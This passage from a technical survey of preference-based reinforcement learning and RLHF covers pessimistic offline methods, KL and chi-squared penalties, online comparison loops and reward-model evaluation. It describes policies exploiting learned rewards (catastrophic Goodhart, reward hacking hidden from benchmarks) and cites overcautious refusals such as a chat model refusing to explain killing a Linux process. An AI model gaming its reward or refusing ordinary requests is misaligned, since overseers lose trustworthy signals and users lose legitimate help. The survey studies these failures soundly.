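The exact algorithm of Zhan and colleagues is usually impossible to run because it would have to search over all policies and, for each one, over all the reward functions in the confidence set. Practical versions replace this search with a method that needs less computation.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a game between a policy and an adversary. Their algorithm, APPO, first fits a reward model r̂ in the ordinary way. The adversary then looks for a reward function r that makes

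[return of the policy under r − return of the recordings under r] + λ × [average disagreement between r and r̂]

as small as possible. The disagreement is the absolute difference between the gaps that r and r̂ predict for a random pair of recorded trajectories. The policy then improves itself against the adversary's reward, and the two take turns. In effect, the adversary may lower the reward for unfamiliar behaviour at little cost but has to pay for contradicting r̂ on the recordings. A further step rewrites the game in terms of the policy's estimated returns, so APPO needs no simulator.

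APPO still has a guarantee, under somewhat stronger assumptions about coverage and what functions the networks can represent. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the desired accuracy at the same rate as in Zhan and colleagues' algorithm. The tradeoff for being computable is that halving the error takes about 16 times as many unlabelled recordings, compared with 4 times for the exact algorithm. The proof also requires λ to exceed the coverage ratio, which nobody knows in practice. Kang and Oh used one fixed value of λ in their main experiments and found that many values worked, though tuning helped.

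APPO was tested on eight simulated robot manipulation tasks, with either 500 or 1,000 comparisons per task, for 16 settings in total. A program judged all the comparisons. The recorded robot data is a better test than many standard datasets, because a policy trained on it with random or constant rewards fails. The main baseline fitted the same reward model and then applied a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm. APPO succeeded more often than the baseline in 8 settings and less often in the other 8. Its average success rate was 55%, against 50% for the baseline.

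The averages obscure large differences between tasks. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded in 64% of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall, while the rival method succeeded in 0.3%. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded in 27% and the rival in 87%. The rival was also conservative about unfamiliar actions, so the experiment compares two kinds of caution and doesn't show how much either improves on using none.

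A cruder approach is to forbid unfamiliar actions. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) train a network to copy the recorded actions, then let the new policy deviate from that network's output by at most a fixed amount in each dimension. The policy trains within those limits in a simulator, using a frozen reward model. The 2025 journal version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, describes the method as a constraint on policies.

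The 2024 experiments used nine standard datasets from the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. A program answered a million comparisons for each dataset. The table shows total scores across all nine.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 439.0 |
| Training on the learned reward, no penalty | 521.3 |
| Training on the learned reward, KL penalty | 530.2 |
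| Offline reinforcement learning on the learned reward | 587.4 |
| Training on the learned reward, constrained actions | 669.6 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on the true reward | 730.5 |

The KL penalty added 9 points to the total, while the constraint added 148. In some runs without the constraint, the learned return rose while the true return fell, with or without the KL penalty. The penalty still beat the constraint on two of the three Hopper datasets, and a different penalty strength might have done better overall.

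These scores overstate how well every method that trained on the learned reward would do in practice, because Xu and colleagues reported the best policy from any point in training, which nobody could identify without the true reward. Shin and colleagues found that some Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets give good results even with a constant reward, so part of the benefit may come from staying close to recordings of competent behavior. The constraint also lacks a proof like APPO's. It limits each action separately, but many small deviations in a row can still take the robot into states that aren't in the recordings.

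Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, try to get more coverage out of each comparison. The recordings are fixed, but the algorithm chooses which pairs to show the judge. It trains several reward models on the answers so far, estimates future returns under each, and picks the pair of trajectories whose estimated difference in return varies most across the models. Suppose one model's estimates are 5 for trajectory A and 4 for trajectory B, while another's are 2 and 4. The two models rank the trajectories differently, so the judge's answer would be informative. If the second model's estimates were 2 and 1, both models would put A ahead by 1, and a comparison couldn't help decide between them.

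All the questions come before the final policy training, so this is still a single pass. To guard against overestimates in that training, OPRIDE lowers the discount factor at the steps where its estimates of future return vary most. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, a predicted future return of 100 counts as 90 instead of 99. Lowering the discount factor is pessimistic only if rewards are positive, as Yang and colleagues assume. A predicted return of −100 would count as −90 instead of −99, making the estimate more optimistic.

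They report strong results on robot manipulation with as few as ten comparisons per task. Their theoretical analysis covers an idealised procedure with explicit confidence sets, not the networks they trained. Even well-chosen questions give no information about behaviour that shares no relevant features with the recordings.

### When a KL penalty works as pessimism

Most language-model developers rely on the KL penalty instead of confidence sets or adversaries. Zhu and colleagues regard such penalties as a way to introduce pessimism during policy training, and their analysis gives a reason for using one. But the penalty depends only on how the policy's probabilities have changed, not on how uncertain the reward is, so whether it is strong enough depends on how large the reward model's errors can get.

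Suppose the errors are independent of the true reward and *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, the chance of an error above M might be 1/M⁴. Suppose also that 1% of the policy's probability is moved onto the responses with the largest errors. The table shows what happens as these responses get rarer. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the reference.

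| Reference probability of these responses | Error above | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 1 | 0.13 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 10 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10,000 | 100 | 0.31 | 10¹² |

From the first row to the last, the score rises a thousandfold but the KL divergence rises only about ninefold. A policy can raise its score without limit while its KL divergence falls towards zero, by moving less and less probability onto rarer and rarer responses. Its true reward stays where it started, because the errors are unrelated to quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a result of this kind in 2024 and named it *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

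With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, even the responses in the last row would have errors of only about 8, and the average score would rise by less than 0.1. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed in this way and independent of the true reward, loosening the KL penalty leads to higher true reward. They also measured existing language reward models and found the results consistent with light-tailed errors, which makes failures caused by heavy tails seem less likely. But a reward model that has learned to reward length or agreement makes errors that are not independent of the true reward, and the proof doesn't cover those.

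The chi-squared divergence responds much more strongly to rare behaviour. For a policy π and a reference π₀, it is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference. It leads to a bound that holds for errors of any shape, provided their variance is finite:

average error under π − average error under π₀ ≤ √(chi-squared × variance of the error under π₀)

Fitting a reward model on responses from the reference policy keeps the variance small, and limiting the divergence stops optimisation from magnifying that variance. The divergence also measures coverage, because adding 1 to it gives the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's responses. This ratio is how many times more likely the new policy is to produce a response than the reference policy.

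Huang, Zhan and colleagues used this in 2024 to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO represents the reward of a response as β ln z plus a constant, where z is the factor by which the response's probability has changed. Their version replaces β ln z with β(z + ln z), which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They prove a guarantee that, like those for the pessimistic algorithms, depends on coverage of a single good policy.

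In the earlier example with β = 1, a one-in-a-million response with a score of 20 became almost certain under the KL penalty alone. With the extra term, z + ln z can reach only about 21 if other responses score about 0, so z is about 18 and the policy produces that response about 18 times in a million.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan apply a similar argument to the states and actions that a policy visits. Suppose that the learned and true rewards have correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour, and measure each in standard deviations on that behaviour. Then the chi-squared bound gives

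true gain ≥ [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)] / ρ

With ρ = 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a learned gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.38. With a divergence of 100, the learned gain has to exceed 6 before the formula guarantees any improvement. A high correlation on the recordings therefore guarantees little about a policy that has moved far from them. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising divergence in the states and actions visited instead of in action probabilities, since a slight change in each action can lead a robot into completely different states. They report that this prevented reward hacking more effectively than the usual KL penalty, including in language-model training.

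Either penalty can also be too cautious, because it treats all departures from the reference policy alike. In the four-action problem, the best action, action 4, appeared in no comparison. If the reference policy chose only among the compared actions, both divergences would be infinite for any policy that took action 4, so the penalised policy could never choose it. The confidence set allowed action 4 because it measured uncertainty about the reward, and the comparisons had already given enough information about the only feature that mattered.

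## Collecting new comparisons while the policy trains

Pessimism keeps a policy away from behaviour that the comparisons barely cover. The alternative is to let the policy try that behaviour and have people judge it. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by running three processes at once: the policy was trained against the current reward model, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was trained on their answers.

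The earlier robot with one strange, harmful behaviour shows why this helps. The reward model scored that behaviour 10 points above ordinary behaviour, but too few of the original pairs included it for the mistake to affect the loss much. Once the policy behaves strangely 10% of the time, 18% of new random pairs show one strange clip and one ordinary clip. The reward model predicts with near certainty that people will prefer the strange clip, but they choose the ordinary one. Each such answer adds about 10 to the loss, so refitting quickly lowers the strange behaviour's score.

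Collecting new comparisons works best while the policy still produces a mix of strange and ordinary behaviour. If the policy always behaves strangely, both clips in every new pair are strange, and comparing them doesn't show how strange behaviour ranks against ordinary behaviour. Some pairs then have to include older clips or clips from a different policy.

The loop is also worse at correcting underestimates than overestimates. If the reward model scores the best behaviour too low, training doesn't push the policy towards it, so people can't compare it unless the policy produces it by chance. That is more likely if training rewards the policy for varying its actions.

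### Many labels early, fewer later

For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected 25% of the comparisons from an untrained policy at the start of training, which is 175 out of 700. They then lowered the labelling rate in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half after 2 million frames and to a tenth after 18 million. For Atari, they took 500 of the 5,500 comparisons from an untrained policy and used 5 million in the formula instead of 2 million. In a run of 50 million frames, about half of the remaining 5,000 labels would then arrive in the first 10 to 12 million.

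The early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start. In the Atari games, the team trained the reward model before the policy began learning, because a policy that starts with an untrained reward model may learn bad behavior that later training doesn't correct. The later labels let the reward model adapt as the policy reaches new situations. Without them, some Pong agents ended up in endless rallies.

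The Atari reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the training data therefore contained no comparisons of the untrained policy. This is fine for an agent that no longer plays like a beginner, but it could be a problem for anyone who later uses the finished reward model to train a new agent from scratch.

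The contractors who judged the comparisons didn't keep exactly to the schedule. Their uneven pace may have concentrated their labels on a narrow range of situations, and progress on Hopper became irregular when one contractor didn't follow the usual timing. On most of the Atari games, a set of human labels was often about as useful as a set of program-generated labels 40% smaller.

### Weekly updates for a chatbot

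In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a slower version of the loop on a language model. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose the better of two responses at each turn. About once a week, for roughly five weeks, the team had crowdworkers chat with the best policy it had trained, added their comparisons to the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

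The table shows the three sources of the helpfulness comparisons. The final reward model was trained on all three, and the last column gives its accuracy on held-out comparisons from each.

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several responses (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

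The reward model was least accurate on the responses it scored highest. Some of this inaccuracy is unavoidable because good responses differ less from one another. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model correctly predicts only 74% of their choices when two responses' scores differ by 1.05, and 67% when they differ by 0.71.

Bai and colleagues had better evidence that high scores were unreliable. They split their earlier data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one of the models. The two models gave the policies similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other one. Even with the weekly updates, crowdworkers' preferences between successive policies didn't match the predictions from the reward model's scores.

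Reinforcement learning also makes a model's responses less varied, which limits what can be learned from new comparisons. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by deploying several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and different points in training. A crowdworker could then compare a response showing a habit that one version had picked up with a response from a version that lacked it.

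To test whether the new data helped, the team trained two policies with the same settings and 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the starting model, and the other used an equal mixture of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. But only a third of the mixture came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly loop. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which would favour the later data.

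### New responses without new judgments

Researchers often call language-model training "online" when the policy generates new responses, even if their scores come only from a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. The usual offline alternative is DPO or a similar method.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the offline methods need broader coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the first two are equally good. The reference policy gives each of those two half the time and never gives the third. A policy that gives the three with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, so training on this data does not discourage the third response, however bad it is. DPO therefore has a guarantee only under *global coverage*, meaning that the reference policy gives every response often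 enough relative to any policy that training might produce.

Two-phase training charges the policy for the responses it actually writes, so a response that the reference policy never gives would cost an infinite amount. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, then

KL divergence ≤ 2R/β

A policy that went further would gain at most 2R but incur a penalty of more than 2R, so it would score lower than the reference policy. The reference policy therefore only has to cover the policies within that distance, a condition Song and colleagues call *local coverage*.

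This guarantee can still be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, so the policy could always give a response that the reference policy would give about twice in a billion attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially in this way, and their guarantee is useful only when the coverage within the limit is reasonably good.

Their analysis also suggests improving DPO by having the policy write new responses and using them only to calculate the KL penalty, so no reward model or person has to score them. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, this raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse than published results for PPO.

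But coverage doesn't explain the whole difference. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained online and offline policies with the same loss and varied only where the responses came from. They used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. On all four datasets, the policies that trained on their own new responses reached higher peak performance, and they generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though the researchers tried several settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

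They then saved all the responses from the online runs, shuffled them, and trained offline on them. The shuffled data had the same coverage as the online data, but training on it closed most of the gap on only one of the four datasets. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm. Training offline on responses from the finished online policy didn't help much either, even though they were much better than the original ones. Offline training did improve when the compared responses were close to what the starting policy would write. It seems to matter that the policy gets feedback on responses it is currently likely to give, whatever else the dataset contains.

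Swamy and colleagues (2025) confirmed the advantage of new responses in experiments on Reddit summaries, but found that it nearly disappeared when writing a summary was as easy as judging one. The models in all these experiments were small by current standards.

New responses also can't keep the reward model accurate without new judgments. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the reward model's accuracy fell as the policy's responses moved away from those in the original comparisons.

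### Cost and risk

New judgments were cheap in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that language models are more expensive to update, so developers collect comparisons in large batches between updates. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow. Interactive tasks also require people to spend time with the agent. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers ran two rounds of the loop on an agent that builds towers on request, and collected 55,000 episodes with people before the first round of reinforcement learning.

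The policy also has to act before it performs well. A simulated Hopper can fall thousands of times without damage, but a real robot may break. In intensive care, where the timing and dose of a treatment can determine whether a patient lives, nobody could let a half-trained policy try out treatments on patients.

### Starting from demonstrations or old comparisons

One way to reduce the risk is to start with a policy that already behaves sensibly. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) analyse BRIDGE, a method that does this in three steps.

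1. Learn a policy by imitating n expert demonstrations, and estimate from them how the environment responds to actions.
2. Find all the policies whose trajectories would be close enough to the imitator's that the expert's own policy could be among them. The size of this set shrinks like 1/√n.
3. In each of T rounds, choose two policies from the set about which the comparisons so far leave the most doubt, and ask a person to compare a trajectory from each.

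The regret in a round is the average amount by which the two policies fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total over all rounds is at most

√T × √ln(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ)

where γ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any situation that it visits at all. With 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 59 for 100 demonstrations and about 11 for 10,000. The policies that people see also stay close to the expert's behaviour, which makes the loop safer.

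Macuglia and colleagues report that combining imitation with online comparisons gave lower regret in simulated control tasks than using either alone. But their theory assumes that the expert's policy is optimal, so imitation would be enough if demonstrations were unlimited. The theory doesn't cover tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by the simulated Hopper robot.

The algorithm in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from recorded comparisons by a judge who may be careless or may misunderstand the task. It uses them to work out which rewards and environments are plausible. In each round, it draws two plausible combinations of reward and environment at random, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the judge to compare the results. If the two policies behave differently, the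 judge's answer helps to decide between the combinations.

Only the final policy counts towards the regret here, so the agent can behave badly while it gathers information. This suits a simulator better than a hospital. The regret bound shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, and the old comparisons multiply it by roughly

exp(−N(1 − p)³/8)

where p is an upper limit on how often the judge picks the worse trajectory. With 100 old comparisons, this factor is about 0.0001 if p is 10% and 0.014 if p is 30%, so the judge's competence matters a great deal. The analysis assumes a finite number of states and known features. In two benchmark environments, the algorithm beat DPO and a similar offline method. Unlike the online language-model experiments, this one did include new comparisons, but it didn't involve language models.

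### Comparing behaviour that never happened

People can also judge behaviour before the agent carries it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) describes ReQueST, which generates hypothetical trajectories and has a user label them with rewards instead of comparing them. A learned model of the environment keeps the trajectories realistic enough for the user to understand. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on image classification, two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game.

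*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) presents Sim-OPRL, a method that learns from comparisons and needs no environment data beyond recorded trajectories. It learns a model of the environment from the recordings and fits several reward models to the judge's answers so far. It then trains a candidate policy for each reward model, simulates what the candidates would do, and shows the judge the pair of simulated trajectories on which the reward models disagree most. The candidates avoid situations where the environment model's predictions are uncertain, since comparing unrealistic behaviour would waste a question.

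The table shows how many comparisons each approach needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The first column covers Shin and colleagues' method, which picks the most informative pairs of recorded trajectories.

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Simulated trajectories | Real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
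| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated trajectories helped in every task, most of all in the simulation of patients with sepsis. They could also let doctors judge simulated patients without seeing real medical records. But for sepsis, real interaction needed only a third as many comparisons as simulated trajectories did, because it improves the environment model as well as the reward model.

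Sim-OPRL can't make up for poor recordings. If errors in the environment model alone would lower the policy's score by ε₀ points, and the policy must score within ε points of the best, the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/(ε − ε₀)². When ε is 20, an ε₀ of 15 requires four times as many comparisons as an ε₀ of 10, and no number is guaranteed to be enough if ε₀ is also 20. Recordings of good behaviour usually helped, but recordings of only the best behaviour made the reward hard to learn because they had too little variety to compare.

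A faulty environment model can also mislead the judge. If the model lets a robot pass through a wall in a maze, someone asked which trajectory is better at reaching the goal may well choose the one that goes through the wall. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) therefore ask which trajectory is more physically realistic, and use the answers to repair the environment model instead of fitting a reward. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace each trajectory's total reward with the logarithm of its probability under the environment model. Training then makes the realistic trajectory more likely.

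RENEW draws its questions mainly from situations where several copies of the environment model disagree. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correct predictions in 10 × 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions came from random situations. In 20 × 20 mazes, the difference was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, questions from random situations made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

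This method is suited to repairing an existing model rather than building one, because learning the environment from scratch took about a million comparisons to reach the accuracy that 1,000 observed steps gave. A program that knew the true environment supplied all the answers. The experiments measured prediction errors but did not test whether a policy trained in the repaired model performed better.

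### What new comparisons can't correct

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help when the judge can't see what matters. The standard reward functions for the 2017 robot tasks penalise large motor forces, which are invisible in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. A judge who cared about motor wear couldn't have expressed that preference, however many clips they compared. Short clips of Qbert can also be confusing, which may be why human labels worked so badly in that game.

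Judges can also make the same mistake in every round. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. Another week of comparisons from the same people would add more training examples that favor broken links, and the next policy might well produce more such links.

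The question crowdworkers are asked also affects what the policy learns. When testing for harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked them to pick the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response. The data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful reply late in a hostile conversation. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to ask for the best response in future.

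The loop also stops correcting errors when people stop providing comparisons. If the policy keeps training, it trains against a frozen reward model, the setting in which Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation. Even before comparisons stop, a falling label rate makes people less likely to catch an exploit that appears late. The Atari schedule had reduced the rate to about a tenth of its initial value by 50 million frames.

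Collecting new comparisons during training also cannot prepare the reward model for a change in the environment after the last comparison. If people compared a CoinRun agent's play throughout training, but only on the original levels, the reward model might still reward the agent for going right after the coin had moved.

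## Testing a reward model before relying on it

In a single pass, nobody compares the new policy's behaviour during training, so the reward model's mistakes go uncorrected. A developer can still look for them before releasing the policy. The easiest test needs only comparisons that the developer kept out of the training data.

### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the judge's preferred item higher. It estimates how often the model would agree with the same judges on new pairs of the same kind. With 500 comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

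A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret because inconsistent judges limit the score of even a perfect model. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum for language reward models at 60–75%. A score of 70% could therefore come from an excellent model with inconsistent judges or a flawed model with consistent ones.

Lambert and Calandra call the deeper problem *objective mismatch*. Developers train the reward model to agree with judges, train the policy to score highly with it, and evaluate the result on something else, such as usefulness to customers. They tend to assume that progress on one goal brings progress on the others. One of the paper's examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process", which means stopping a program.

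That paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the true reward gained by optimizing against it. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in one training set, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the gain from best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the gain from PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Randomly flipped labels are also a fairly mild fault, because they don't teach a model to reward the wrong feature. Tien and colleagues' Reacher model had learned to reward a wrong feature, and the policy trained on it had a 10% success rate even though the model's accuracy was 96.6%.

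The choice of test pairs matters too. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response was among the best available and the other was middling, presumably because PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses. Judging more responses per prompt also helped, even with the same annotation budget.

### Accurate but slow to learn from

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low *reward variance*, meaning that the scores differ little across the responses the policy is likely to give.

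Suppose a policy nearly always gives one of three responses, equally often, with true rewards of −1, 0 and 1. A reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and gives its higher and lower scores to responses that the policy almost never gives. It ranks the three responses correctly, but the variance of its scores is 10,000 times smaller than that of the true rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so this lower bound is about 22 times higher than with the true reward.

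They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They also built a perfectly accurate one by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven reward functions on a common scale.

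| Reward function | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, though, the policy's true reward levels off sooner when it is trained on a learned reward, and may fall. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, but these figures come from only a few reward models.

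Low variance in the reward model's scores adds to the part of regret that arises when training does not reach the highest score. It doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, for which a perfect ranking is always optimal. A developer can measure this variance without human judgments by sampling several responses to each prompt from the policy and scoring them. The measurement applies only to that policy, since the same reward model may separate another policy's responses well.

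### Distance from a known reward

If the true reward is known, a developer can compare the learned reward with it directly. A simple comparison can be misleading, because potential shaping can change a reward function without changing which policies are best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a measure that removes differences due to shaping before comparing the two functions.

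1. Choose a distribution of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. For each reward function R, replace R(s, a, s′) with

   R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

   where the average is over random states S and S′ and random actions A.
3. Find the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the chosen transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

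Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The first term in the average then contains −γΦ(s′) and the second contains Φ(s), which cancel what shaping added. The distance is 0 for two equivalent reward functions, 1 for two opposite ones, and 0.1 for two with a correlation of 0.98.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They included a reward function, Mirage, that equals the true reward except that it is higher near a spot agents rarely visit. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and after moving the wall.

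| Reward function | Distance, random agent's transitions | Distance, expert's transitions | Distance, mixture | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

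For the learned rewards, the distance predicted the return well whichever transitions the researchers used. But Mirage looked almost perfect on both the random agent's and the expert's transitions, even though it produced one of the worst policies. Its flaw showed up only on the mixture, because agents there both got past the wall and strayed from the direct path.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

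16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those of the two optimal policies. This guarantee is loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, no regret can exceed 200, but even with perfect coverage (K = 1) the bound falls below 200 only when the distance is under 0.125. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's kind can limit regret as a share of the range of possible returns. Another problem, which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, is that step 2 asks the reward model about transitions outside its training data, where its scores are unreliable.

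EPIC also ignores any constant added to the reward. This is harmless if episodes never end, as the theory assumes. But in the earlier example, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step made an agent avoid its goal. EPIC would put the distance between the rewards with and without the added 0.1 at zero if the chosen transitions all came from before the end of an episode.

Outside benchmarks, the biggest obstacle is that nobody has the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in trained on a much larger set of human answers. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a model within 0.10 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to show that the stand-in is that close. They also suggest comparing reward models with one another and trusting the largest cluster. This is weak evidence when all the models were trained on the same comparisons, because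 they may share a mistake.

### Training a fresh agent

A test closer to actual use is to freeze the reward model, train a new agent on it from scratch and watch what the agent does. McKinney and colleagues argue that this should be a standard test, and the maze experiment supports them. For two reward functions learned from demonstrations, the policies trained alongside the reward functions had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, while new policies trained from scratch had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

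The second phase of a single-pass pipeline already trains an agent on a frozen reward model, but one successful run is weak evidence that the reward model is reliable. If one in five training runs fails, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Retraining can also give the wrong result. A good reward model fails the test if the learning algorithm is too weak to optimise it, and a bad one can pass if its faults don't matter in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned to rank C above B. An agent trained on this model still goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

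When no true reward is known, people have to judge the fresh agent. They can compare its clips with clips from the reference policy and from earlier in training, without knowing which is which. If the learned return keeps rising while people's preference for the new clips falls, that is a sign of overoptimisation. If the judges dislike the final policy, comparing its learned return with the reference policy's, as Tien and colleagues did, can show whether the problem lies in the reward model or the learning algorithm.

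*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this kind of test relies on human approval, as the training did, so both can fail in the same way. Judges who thought the robot gripper was holding its object would have approved the trained policy too. The evaluators therefore need something the original judges lacked, such as a second camera angle or time to check facts. General ability tests are a poor substitute. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some language models learned to exploit their reward while their scores on broad benchmarks such as Arena-Hard barely fell.

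### Public benchmarks

Developers who use someone else's language reward model often choose it by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the model must score the one good response above three others, so guessing scores 25% on those prompts. The benchmark is harder than the original RewardBench, on which leading models scored 20 or more points higher, and *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) still used it.

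Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark scores predict useful results. The scores did predict performance in best-of-n sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models when each model picked the best of 16 responses. The researchers also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
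|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, moderate to good | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched to the policy, poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From another model lineage or trained on other prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

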